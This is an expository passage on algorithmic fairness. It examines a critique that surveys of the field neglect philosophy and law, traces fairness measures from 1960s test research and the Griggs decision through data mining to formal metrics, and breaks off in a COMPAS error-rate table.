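# Surveys of fairness in machine learning and their treatment of philosophy and law

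## What fairness surveys cover and what critics say they omit

Machine learning means fitting a statistical model to past records and using it to predict outcomes for new cases. Lenders use it to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to predict who will need extra care, and courts in the United States to predict who is likely to commit another crime. These predictions help determine who gets credit, treatment or release from custody, so researchers have tried to work out when a model treats groups of people unfairly and what to do about it. This field is called "fair machine learning" or "algorithmic fairness".

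*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) opens with a case that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered in 2019. A tool that US health systems apply to roughly 200 million people a year used patients' predicted health-care costs to estimate how sick they were. Black patients face more barriers to care and so spend less on it, which made them look healthier than they were. They made up 17.7 percent of the patients the tool picked for extra care, but would have made up 46.5 percent without the bias.

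A fairness metric is a quantity that researchers calculate for each group and compare across groups, using a model's predictions and usually the true outcomes. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal approval rates, so a lender satisfies it by approving half of the men who apply and half of the women. Other metrics compare the model's error rates across groups. Researchers use these metrics to make a looser idea of fairness precise. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) defines a fair decision as one that shows no "prejudice or favoritism" towards people or groups because of traits they were born with or acquired later. This definition does not specify which rates a lender must equalize.

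A survey reviews a large body of research, sorts it into categories and describes it in a common notation, usually without adding a new method. A textbook builds a subject up from its foundations and can leave out most of the literature. The main textbook discussed here is *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2019), which first circulated as an online draft. In the preface to a later version, Barocas and colleagues state that it "is not a survey".

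Newcomers have good reason to start with works like these. Barocas and colleagues write that thousands of related papers appeared during their last five years of work on the book. Authors also use different names for the same idea, such as demographic parity, statistical parity and group fairness. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" and wrote a catalogue of definitions in response. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, found the area "hard to penetrate for newcomers" and offered an "entry-level overview" to readers who already know some applied machine learning. Surveys had become numerous enough that *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) has a section describing earlier ones.

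Teachers use these works too. The textbook by Barocas and colleagues grew out of three university courses in 2017, according to *About the book*. Dozens of courses have since covered its material, according to a Max Planck Institute page on the finished volume. A Purdue University course folder from spring 2026 contains a copy of *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, seven years after its first version. A gap in a work used for teaching matters more than one in an ordinary research paper, because a beginner may not know that anything is missing.

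### The criticism and its targets

Carey and Wu, two computer scientists at the University of Arkansas, criticize existing surveys and textbooks in a short passage on related work near the end of their guide. They grant that these works "do a good job of explaining the mathematical and algorithmic aspects" of fairness in machine learning, but say they "often leave out critical discussion of philosophical and legal groundings". Carey and Wu hold that a system needs those groundings to be sociotechnical and not merely technical. The term "sociotechnical" comes from science and technology studies and describes a system with both technical and social parts. For a loan model, the social parts would include the staff who act on the score, the bank's rules for appeals, the way past repayments got into the records, and credit law.

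Carey and Wu cite three works in making this criticism: the survey by Caton and Haas, the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues, and the 2019 online draft of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Their loose wording makes the criticism harder to check. They write "often", which allows for exceptions, but don't identify which of the three works is one. "Critical" could mean essential or evaluative, and a survey that lists a few statutes without assessing them would pass under the first meaning but not the second. Carey and Wu also refer to "survey papers and textbooks" in one sentence and "these survey papers" in the next, although one of the three works is a textbook.

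The criticized surveys had different aims. Caton and Haas say they focus on technical approaches, but they agree with the critics, in passing, that the philosophical and ethical debates on defining fairness are "often overlooked in the ML literature". Mehrabi and colleagues set out to list biased applications, sources of bias and definitions of fairness.

The criticism is harder to apply to the textbook. Barocas and colleagues described the 2019 draft as "confronting difficult moral questions", which suggests they did not plan to leave philosophy out. A short notice from August 2020, downes.ca's *Fairness and machine learning* (2020), mentions that several chapters were still incomplete. The finished book, which Barocas and colleagues published with MIT Press in 2023, has chapters on moral philosophy and on US law, so a judgment of the draft does not apply to the book that students read now.

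Carey and Wu object to how the field has divided its labour, but they still rely on the works they criticize. They take their main classification of metrics from the textbook draft and refer readers to the two surveys for methods of reducing bias, which their own guide does not cover.

In the same passage, Carey and Wu also make the converse complaint, that papers connecting fairness metrics to philosophy or law "often do not go in depth" on the technical and mathematical side. They cite four papers on philosophy, by Reuben Binns; Hoda Heidari and colleagues; Falaah Arif Khan and colleagues; and Michelle Seng Ah Lee and colleagues. They cite another four on law, by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst; Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Raji; Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues; and Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues. The criticism fits some of these papers better than others. Barocas and Selbst wrote for a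 law review and did not need proofs. However, Heidari and colleagues express moral theories as formal models and derive fairness metrics from them, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues published at a data-mining conference. At least two of the eight papers therefore combine technical work with philosophy or law, which Carey and Wu say the literature treats separately.

### A lending example

A hypothetical example shows what the metrics measure and what they omit. A lender receives applications for the same loan from 100 people in each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 50 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 50 people, of whom 40 repay. In group B, 20 would repay, and the lender approves 20 people, of whom 16 repay.

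Statisticians sort such results into four categories. A "positive" here is an applicant the lender approves because it expects repayment. A true positive is approved and repays, a false positive is approved and defaults, a false negative is refused but would have repaid, and a true negative is refused and would have defaulted. Group A has 40 true positives, 10 false positives, 10 false negatives and 40 true negatives. Group B has 16, 4, 4 and 76, in the same order. Five rates can be calculated from these counts.

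| Rate | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who would repay | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the lender approves | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| True positive rate | Share of those who would repay whom the lender approves | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of those who would default whom the lender approves | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
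| Positive predictive value | Share of approved applicants who repay | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |

Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of creditworthy applicants in both group A and group B, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay in either group. The lender treats the groups equally by these two measures, but it approves members of group A at two and a half times the rate of group B, and applicants who would default are four times as likely to get a loan if they belong to group A. Calculating these rates correctly does not settle which of them should count in judging whether the lender is fair.

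The lender could equalize the selection rates by approving 50 people in group B, but at least 30 of them would default, since only 20 applicants in that group would repay. It could instead cut approvals in group A to 20, but then at least 30 of the 50 creditworthy applicants there would go without a loan. It also matters why the base rates differ. Group B may have lower incomes because employers shut its members out of better jobs, and whether a lender should have to make up for that is a question for moral and political philosophy.

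The true positive rate and the positive predictive value in the table are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the true positives, and here both come to 80 percent. Even Carey and Wu write at one point that predictive parity, the metric that requires equal positive predictive values, depends on true positive rates. The example also assumes knowledge that no real lender has. A bank can calculate its selection rate and positive predictive value from its own files, but it has to estimate the other three rates because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

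A false positive also means different things in different settings. In lending, it is a loan to someone who cannot pay it back, which harms the bank and often the borrower. In a court tool that predicts reoffending, it is a person the tool wrongly rates as dangerous.

### The legal terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. The list varies by sector. For credit, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers attributes including race, sex, age, national origin, marital status and receipt of public assistance, according to a table in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, the textbook's law chapter. Caton and Haas use "sensitive" and "protected" interchangeably. Carey and Wu prefer "marginalization attribute" because they share the computer scientist Lelia Hampton's view that society oppresses these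 groups rather than protecting them.

US law has two main categories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender demands a higher income from Black applicants than from white ones. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disproportionately burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. These are the nearest counterparts to the US categories, but the tests differ. For example, direct discrimination does not require intent.

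If groups A and B differ by race, the table does not prove disparate treatment, because it does not show how the lender reached its decisions. A plaintiff could begin a disparate-impact case with evidence like the gap between approval rates of 50 and 20 percent. In employment law, which the textbook chapter uses as its model, the employer may then offer a business justification for the gap, and the plaintiff may reply that another practice would serve the business as well with less harm, so a court could rule for either side on the same numbers.

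For credit, even that starting point is now in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the federal rules under the credit act, removed every reference to disparate impact from its regulation, effective 21 July. The change alters the weight that the lender's selection rates carry under the regulation, though the rates themselves are the same. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading. The Federal Trade Commission then stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims as well, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the new rule, according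 to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organizations representing them.

### Three claims inside the criticism

Carey and Wu make three claims in their charge and the argument around it, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The simplest criticism is that the surveys omit the philosophical and legal material. Readers can check this by reading the surveys, as long as they distinguish passing mentions from explanations and the textbook draft from the finished book.

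Carey and Wu also argue that the omission leads readers into error. Without philosophy, sociology and law, they write, the choice of a metric "stays firmly technical", and practitioners are "blindly hoping" that it will match society's principles. A reader who has learned only the formulas might, for example, see 80 percent twice in the table and report that the lender is fair, or that it complies with the law. Carey and Wu do not test whether real readers reason this way. A survey could leave out the law without doing harm if its readers already consult a lawyer.

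The most ambitious claim is that adding the missing material would improve practice. Carey and Wu want researchers to be "intimately aware" of the philosophical, social and legal ties of their methods before releasing them, and they believe the work can be meaningful only then. Supporting this claim would take evidence that people who have read such material choose metrics or build systems better than people who have not. The material could also make practice worse, because a short summary of the law may make an engineer overconfident, and it goes out of date. A lender who in August 2026 relied on an accurate 2022 account of the federal credit regulation would have had the disparate-impact rule wrong.

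## 1964 to 2014: fairness measures develop alongside anti-discrimination law

Researchers began to measure unfairness after Congress outlawed some kinds of it. Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred government agencies that receive federal money, including universities, from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Title VII barred employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating on those grounds or by religion or sex. Universities and employers used standardized tests to choose people, so the psychologists who studied tests had to work out whether the tests discriminated. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the research that followed and match its formulas to the fairness formulas used in machine learning.

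Congress had argued about tests while drafting the Act. An Illinois hearing examiner had found that Motorola discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant who took a five-minute screening test, and several senators feared that Title VII would outlaw any test on which white applicants did better. They secured a clause that lets employers use a professionally developed ability test if it is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". The clause left open whether an employer with no wish to discriminate broke the law when its test mostly kept out Black applicants.

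### *Griggs v. Duke Power*

The Supreme Court settled that question in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Thirteen of the 14 Black employees at Duke Power's station in Draper, North Carolina, had sued the company. Until July 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than any job in the other departments. The company had required a high school diploma for most other jobs since 1955, and when it lifted the restriction on Black workers it extended the diploma requirement to transfers out of the Labor Department. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to pass two aptitude tests. Existing employees without a diploma could later transfer by passing tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high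 school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

The Court cited two sets of figures in a footnote to its opinion, neither of them specific to Duke Power's workers. The 1960 census showed that 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In a different case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, 58 percent of white people and 6 percent of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

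All eight justices who took part ruled for the employees. They accepted that the company might have had no intent to discriminate but held that Title VII also bans practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer whose requirement excludes Black workers must show that the requirement relates to job performance. Duke Power could not, because it had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted good work, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do their jobs well without diplomas. This ruling is the origin of disparate impact in US law.

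An analyst can help with both parts of that reasoning by comparing pass rates between groups and checking whether scores predict performance. In its 1970 guidelines, the EEOC had already told employers to have the second kind of evidence, data showing that a test was "predictive of or significantly correlated with" important parts of the work.

### The four-fifths rule

The justices set no minimum size for the gap in pass rates. Four federal agencies supplied a threshold on 25 August 1978 in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the guidelines, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths, or 80 percent, of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

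If the lender in the earlier example were an employer, it would have selected 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The ratio is 20/50 = 0.4, and group B's rate would have to reach 40 percent to pass. Both pairs of figures in *Griggs* would also fail, with ratios of 0.35 for diplomas and 0.10 for tests.

The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, so it is lenient when an employer accepts nearly everyone. An employer that accepts 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another passes with a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects members of the second group five times as often. The guidelines were still in the federal code in June 2026, under the heading *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, though this does not establish how much weight courts give the rule.

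### Definitions of a fair test, 1966 to 1976

Psychologists had started defining fairness five years before *Griggs*. In 1966 Robert Guion, who studied hiring tests, defined unfair discrimination as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of being hired. Hutchinson and Mitchell class this definition as a special case of individual fairness. Guion saw that his definition was hard to apply, because an employer can observe who succeeds after hiring but can only estimate anyone's chances beforehand.

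T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service published the first formal measure of test bias in the same year. She fitted a regression line, the straight line that best predicts an outcome such as college grades from a test score. She defined a test as biased for a group if the line fitted to everyone consistently predicts too high or too low for that group's members. She compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn.

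Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can meet Cleary's criterion and still produce different error rates when the groups have different base rates. He proposed that each group's share of selected candidates be proportional to its share of people who would succeed. Other researchers added conditions over the next five years. In the table, A is the group, R is the test score and Y is the outcome. A candidate passes with a score of at least c, which may differ between groups, and succeeds with an outcome of at least s. P is probability, E is the average and ρ is correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1.

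| Definition | Condition | Modern equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary (1966) | E(Y given R = r) lies on the same line, α + βr, in every group | Sufficiency, if the variables are jointly normal |
| Thorndike (1971) | P(R ≥ c) ÷ P(Y ≥ s) is equal across groups | None |
| Darlington (1971), third definition | ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | Separation, if the variables are jointly normal |
| Darlington (1971), fourth definition | ρ(A,R) = 0 | Independence, if the variables are jointly normal |
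| Cole (1973) | P(R ≥ c given Y ≥ s) is equal across groups | Equal opportunity |
| Linn (1973) | P(Y ≥ s given R ≥ c) is equal across groups | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick (1976), first pair | P(R ≥ c given Y ≥ s) and P(R < c given Y < s) are each equal across groups | Separation |
| Petersen and Novick (1976), second pair | P(Y ≥ s given R ≥ c) and P(Y < s given R < c) are each equal across groups | Sufficiency |

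The lender from the earlier example meets three of these conditions. Its selection rate equals the base rate in both groups, as Thorndike required, and the two figures of 80 percent satisfy Cole's and Linn's conditions. It fails both of Petersen and Novick's pairs. It rejects 80 percent of would-be defaulters in group A and 95 percent in group B. Of the applicants it rejects, 80 percent in group A and 95 percent in group B would have defaulted.

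Richard Darlington made the disagreement easier to see by writing the definitions as correlations between group membership (A), test score (R) and outcome (Y). His first two definitions restate Cleary's criterion as ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) ÷ ρ(R,Y) and Thorndike's as ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y). If group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, as in Darlington's own graph, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it, then the correlation between group and score must be 0.4 for Cleary, 0.2 for Thorndike, 0.1 under Darlington's third definition and zero under his fourth, so no test can meet two of these conditions at once. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated.

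These formulas also show how far a statistical definition could differ from the law. If the test is weaker and its correlation with the outcome is only 0.25, Cleary's criterion requires a correlation of 0.8 between group and score. The worse a test predicts, the more strongly its scores can correlate with race while the test still counts as fair. The Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Griggs* the same year. The tests in that case excluded Black workers, and the Court struck them down because nobody had shown that they predicted performance.

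Nancy Cole's condition reappeared in machine learning in 2016 under the name "equality of opportunity". Robert Linn introduced his condition without recommending it. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick did not recommend either of their pairs of conditions, partly because they believed that the first pair could hold only if base rates were equal. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this was a mistake. The lender, for example, could match group A's true and false positive rates of 80 and 20 percent, despite the different base rates, by approving 16 of the 20 people in group B who would repay and 16 of the 80 who would default.

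The researchers also disagreed about whether to judge a test or its use. Cleary and Darlington asked whether a test was fair, while Thorndike, Linn and Cole asked whether a particular use of it was fair, including the choice of pass mark. The Court's approach was closer to the second, as it wrote that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

### Why the debate faded

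The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to fairness, and research on quantitative definitions seems to have stopped after that. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that the field had found no generally accepted way to tell whether a test is fair, and that the profession and the public often held different views of fairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that interest died out as the work became less tied to the needs of society, politics and law and more to identifying fairness unambiguously.

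Their explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on what participants wrote. The record also fits the simpler explanation that test makers had found an easier problem. From the late 1970s, they checked individual questions for bias by testing whether people of equal ability from different groups were equally likely to answer correctly. They could use the overall test score to measure ability, so they no longer needed an outside outcome such as grades or job performance. Test designers still use this method.

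Political opposition limited the use of group-based definitions of fairness. In 1981 the US Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank each test-taker only against others of the same ethnic group. The practice, which critics called "race-norming", became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

The psychologists of the 1970s failed to agree on a fairness measure even though they had reflected on the moral questions. Darlington proposed that users of a test state how much accuracy they would give up for a more diverse intake, and he included that value in his formula as a number. Linn wrote in 1976 that the models contained implicit values which researchers needed to address openly. In the same year, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt compared the definitions with ethical positions such as individualism and proportional representation. This history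 counts against the strongest of Carey and Wu's claims, that philosophical and legal grounding would improve practice. The psychologists had a good deal of that grounding and still could not agree, although it may have helped them see what they disagreed about.

### Searching records for discriminatory rules

Computer scientists took up the subject about thirty years later, also through civil rights law. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) looked for discrimination in records of past decisions. They used data mining, the automated search for patterns in large sets of records, to find "if-then" rules such as "if an applicant lives in New York City, the lender assigns a bad credit rating". The confidence of a rule is the share of people matching the "if" part for whom the "then" part is true.

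The method compares two rules that differ only by a protected characteristic. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), an extended version of the 2008 work, gives an invented example. The rule for everyone in New York has a confidence of 25 percent, and the rule for Black people there has a confidence of 75 percent. Dividing the second confidence by the first gives the extended lift, 0.75/0.25 = 3. The analyst chooses a threshold, and the program flags every rule whose extended lift reaches it.

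Lenders often do not record race, so the program may have to infer discrimination from other data. In the same example, 95 percent of people in one neighbourhood get a bad rating, and census data show that 80 percent of residents are Black. Of every 100 residents, at most five avoid a bad rating, so even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents (93.75 percent) still get one. The extended lift is therefore at least 0.9375/0.25 = 3.75. The data miners could thus detect redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods where a minority lives, in records that do not mention race. The example also shows why deleting the protected attribute from the data does not stop a model from discriminating.

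In a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, the method found that among people who wanted to buy a used car, women over 52 who were not single received a bad rating about six times as often as average. However, this rule covers only three people. At the same minimum group size, the program extracted 20 million rules that mentioned a potentially protected group, and in a search that large some high ratios will appear by chance. Ruggieri and colleagues note that courts usually expect tests of statistical significance, and address such tests in separate work.

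Ruggieri and colleagues based the extended lift on a principle they found in European, British and Australian legislation: a group's over-representation among people refused a benefit can be a sign of less favourable treatment. But the measure can give a different impression from the four-fifths rule. The lender in the earlier example refuses 80 percent of group B and 65 percent of all applicants, so the extended lift is only 1.23. Its selection ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold in the US guidelines. The analyst has to set the threshold for the extended lift, which is meant to separate lawful from unlawful treatment, because the program cannot supply it. A high lift also doesn't show whether the lender had a good justification.

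In *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (2009), Pedreschi and his co-authors brought more law into their method by using legal concepts, written in a logic program, to guide the search through the rules. Pedreschi, Toon Calders and colleagues, including legal scholars from Bologna, Tilburg, Rotterdam and Leiden, set out research aims in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (2011). By then Faisal Kamiran and Calders had also begun to alter training data so that a model would not learn to discriminate, which led to reweighing.

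### An early survey with law in it

Romei and Ruggieri, two computer scientists at the University of Pisa, then reviewed about fifty years of work in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (2013; in print 2014), sorting it by how researchers collected their data. They explain the law before they introduce any statistics. They distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, describe how the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, and give examples of justifications that a court would accept, such as a transport company's demand for a truck licence.

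According to Romei and Ruggieri, British legislation mentions the difference between refusal rates, the EU's Court of Justice has focused on their ratio, and US courts mainly use the ratio of selection rates. For the lender, these are 30 percentage points, 1.6 and 0.4 respectively. The parties to a case may also dispute which people to count. In a well-known study of university admissions, women seemed to be at a disadvantage across the university, but the gap disappeared when researchers looked at each department separately. Romei and Ruggieri hold that the departmental figures were the right ones because departments made the decisions.

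They took two explanations of discrimination from economics. In Gary Becker's "taste-based" account, prejudiced employers act as if hiring a member of the disfavored group carried an extra cost. In the "statistical" account, employers know little about an individual and judge by the group's average. Sociology and psychology provided theories of how prejudice sustains itself, as well as field experiments. In one experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names received callbacks 10.08 percent of the time, and equivalent résumés with typically African-American names 6.70 percent.

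Romei and Ruggieri also evaluate some of this work. One study they describe found that doctors' prior knowledge of how common a disease is in each group accounted for much of the racial gap in diagnoses of high blood pressure. They object that past discrimination may have distorted that knowledge, in which case using it to explain the gap helps perpetuate the discrimination.

Their legal summaries contain mistakes, though. They describe *Griggs* as a case about an unskilled job that needed no literacy, but Duke Power's requirements applied to the better jobs outside the Labor Department. They treat direct discrimination as intentional, but EU law does not require intent. They also state the four-fifths rule as a comparison with the "unprotected group" instead of the group with the highest rate, which can give a different result when there are more than two groups. If an employer hires 60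 percent of Asian applicants, 50 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the Black rate is 90 percent of the white rate, which passes, but 75 percent of the highest rate, which fails.

The survey is still a clear exception to the charge that technical surveys neglect law, and Carey and Wu do not list it among their three targets. Romei and Ruggieri, who are computer scientists, included a substantial account of the law several years before the surveys that Carey and Wu criticize, so later writers had a model to follow. But their task was easier in one respect, because they were surveying ways to detect discrimination, a legal concept from the start, and wrote before machine-learning researchers had formulated most of the metrics that later surveys catalogued. They also say much less about moral philosophy than about law, chiefly a short contrast between formal equality,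 which treats like cases alike, and substantive equality, which aims at fair outcomes.

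## 2012 to 2017: formal definitions and the proofs that they conflict

The early data miners searched records of past decisions for discrimination. From about 2012, computer scientists asked what conditions a model must meet to make future decisions fairly. Within five years they had written the definitions that later surveys repeat and had proved that several of them cannot be satisfied at the same time.

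In the formulas below, P is probability, G is a person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 for an applicant who would repay, 0 for one who would default) and Ŷ is the model's decision (1 to approve, 0 to refuse).

### Individual fairness

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which appeared at a conference in 2012, starts from a *Wall Street Journal* report on a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups by their browsing, location and shopping. According to the report, Capital One used the groups to choose which credit card to show each visitor. Dwork and colleagues worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers towards worse credit offers.

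They proposed that people who are similar for the task at hand should have similar chances of each outcome:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them, from near 0 for people who are alike in the ways that matter to 1 for people who are very different. M(x) is the set of probabilities the model gives person x, one for each outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The requirement that D be no larger than d is called a Lipschitz condition. For a decision to approve or refuse, D can be the difference between two people's probabilities of approval, so applicants at a distance of 0.1 could have probabilities of 70 and 65 percent but not 70 and 50 percent. The model uses probabilities because a strict cut-off would approve one of two nearly identical applicants and refuse the other.

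A lender can always meet the condition by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the lender choose the compliant model that minimizes its losses.

Most of the definition's moral content is in the distance d, and Dwork et al. admit that justifying a particular distance is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organization might propose it. Citing the philosopher John Rawls, they want it to be public and open to revision. Carey and Wu connect the definition to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency".

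Dwork and colleagues did not think demographic parity was enough. An employer could interview equal shares of both groups but deliberately invite weak candidates from the minority, then use their failure to justify hiring no one from the minority. Parity can also conflict with individual fairness. In one of their examples, scaled here to 1,000 people, 90 of the 100 people in a minority have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900. A lender that shows its better loan offer only to people with high scores treats similar people alike, but it shows the offer to 10 percent of the minority and 90 percent of the majority. To equalize those rates and still treat people with similar scores alike, it has to give all 1,000 people the same chance of seeing the offer.

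Leaving parity out also creates a problem, because a lender hostile to the minority could make the worse offer insulting and so drive away 90 percent of the minority but only 10 percent of the majority. Dwork and colleagues describe a compromise that enforces parity between the groups and keeps the similarity condition strict only within each group. They also consider changing the distances, on the view that people with unequal access to resources may have potential that their measured credentials don't reflect.

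### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) compared decisions with true outcomes, which avoided the problem of measuring similarity. They had two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, which can happen without malice if the lender has little data on the second group. Second, when groups repay at different rates, even a model that predicts every repayment correctly violates demographic parity.

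Their main definition, equalized odds, is:

P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The condition for y = 1 equalizes the true positive rates across groups, and the condition for y = 0 equalizes the false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the condition for y = 1, so people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group.

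Hardt and colleagues wanted the decision-maker to bear the consequences of poor predictions. Under equalized odds, a lender can predict no better for any group than for the one it predicts worst, so it has a reason to collect better data on that group.

### Counterfactual fairness

Equalized odds and equal opportunity take the recorded outcome as a fair standard. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, did not accept this, because past prejudice may have shaped the outcomes. They used a causal model, a set of equations that state which variables affect which others. It includes background factors, U, that nobody observes directly. With X for a person's other recorded characteristics, a model is counterfactually fair if, for every possible decision y and both groups:

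P(Ŷ with G set to A = y, given X = x and G = A) = P(Ŷ with G set to B = y, given X = x and G = A)

Both sides describe the same person, a member of group A with characteristics x. To calculate the right-hand side, an analyst estimates that person's background factors from the data, changes the group in the equations, and recalculates everything that the group affects, including the decision.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour therefore overcharges members of that race, even though it doesn't use race. If the relationships are linear, the insurer can correct this by adding race to the calculation, which lets it subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains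 and keep the part that reflects aggression.

The disagreement with Hardt and colleagues is clearest for a perfect model. Suppose that prejudiced employers keep members of group B out of work, and that more of them default on loans as a result. A model that predicts every default correctly satisfies equalized odds but is not counterfactually fair, because group membership caused some of the defaults.

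The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only factors that group membership does not affect. An analyst has to assume a causal model to identify these factors, and philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to ask what a person would have been like with another race or sex. If the factors are also statistically independent of the group, the resulting model selects both groups at equal rates. Some researchers have called counterfactual fairness "basically demographic parity", but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Equal selection rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness. A lender that approved the taller half of one group and the shorter half of the other would approve both at equal rates, but if the groups had the same distribution of heights, changing an applicant's group would reverse the decision.

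### Independence, separation and sufficiency

The textbook by Barocas and colleagues sorts the group metrics into three families. Each family requires two of the variables G, Y and Ŷ to be statistically independent, and in two of the families this independence is conditional on the third variable.

| Family | Condition | Metric for yes-or-no decisions | Result for the lender in the earlier example |
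|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Ŷ is independent of G | Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | Not met: 50% and 20% |
| Separation | Ŷ is independent of G, given Y | Equal true and false positive rates (equalized odds) | Not met: true positive rates are both 80%, false positive rates 20% and 5% |
| Sufficiency | Y is independent of G, given Ŷ | Equal repayment rates among approved applicants (predictive parity) and among refused ones | Not met: 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups, but 20% and 5% of refused ones would have |

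*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three families, but its formulas contain errors. It describes predictive parity correctly in words but gives the formula for the true positive rate. Carey and Wu also confuse the two. It writes equalized odds as the average of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. If a model has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in one group, and rates of 60 and 40 percent in the other, the differences are 20 and −20 points, so the average is zero even though both rates differ between the groups.

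Their counterfactual version of individual fairness also differs from Kusner and colleagues' version, because it changes a person's group and holds every other characteristic fixed. The insurer that prices by car colour would pass this test, because it does not use race. Carey and Wu said the earlier surveys explained the mathematics well, but some later surveys do not.

### The dispute over COMPAS

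The conflict between separation and sufficiency became a public controversy in 2016. US courts use COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe, to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked whether each person was arrested again within two years. The county mainly used the scores to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. A "positive" is therefore bad for the defendant, unlike in the lending example.

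| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
| False negatives | 532 | 461 |
| True negatives | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

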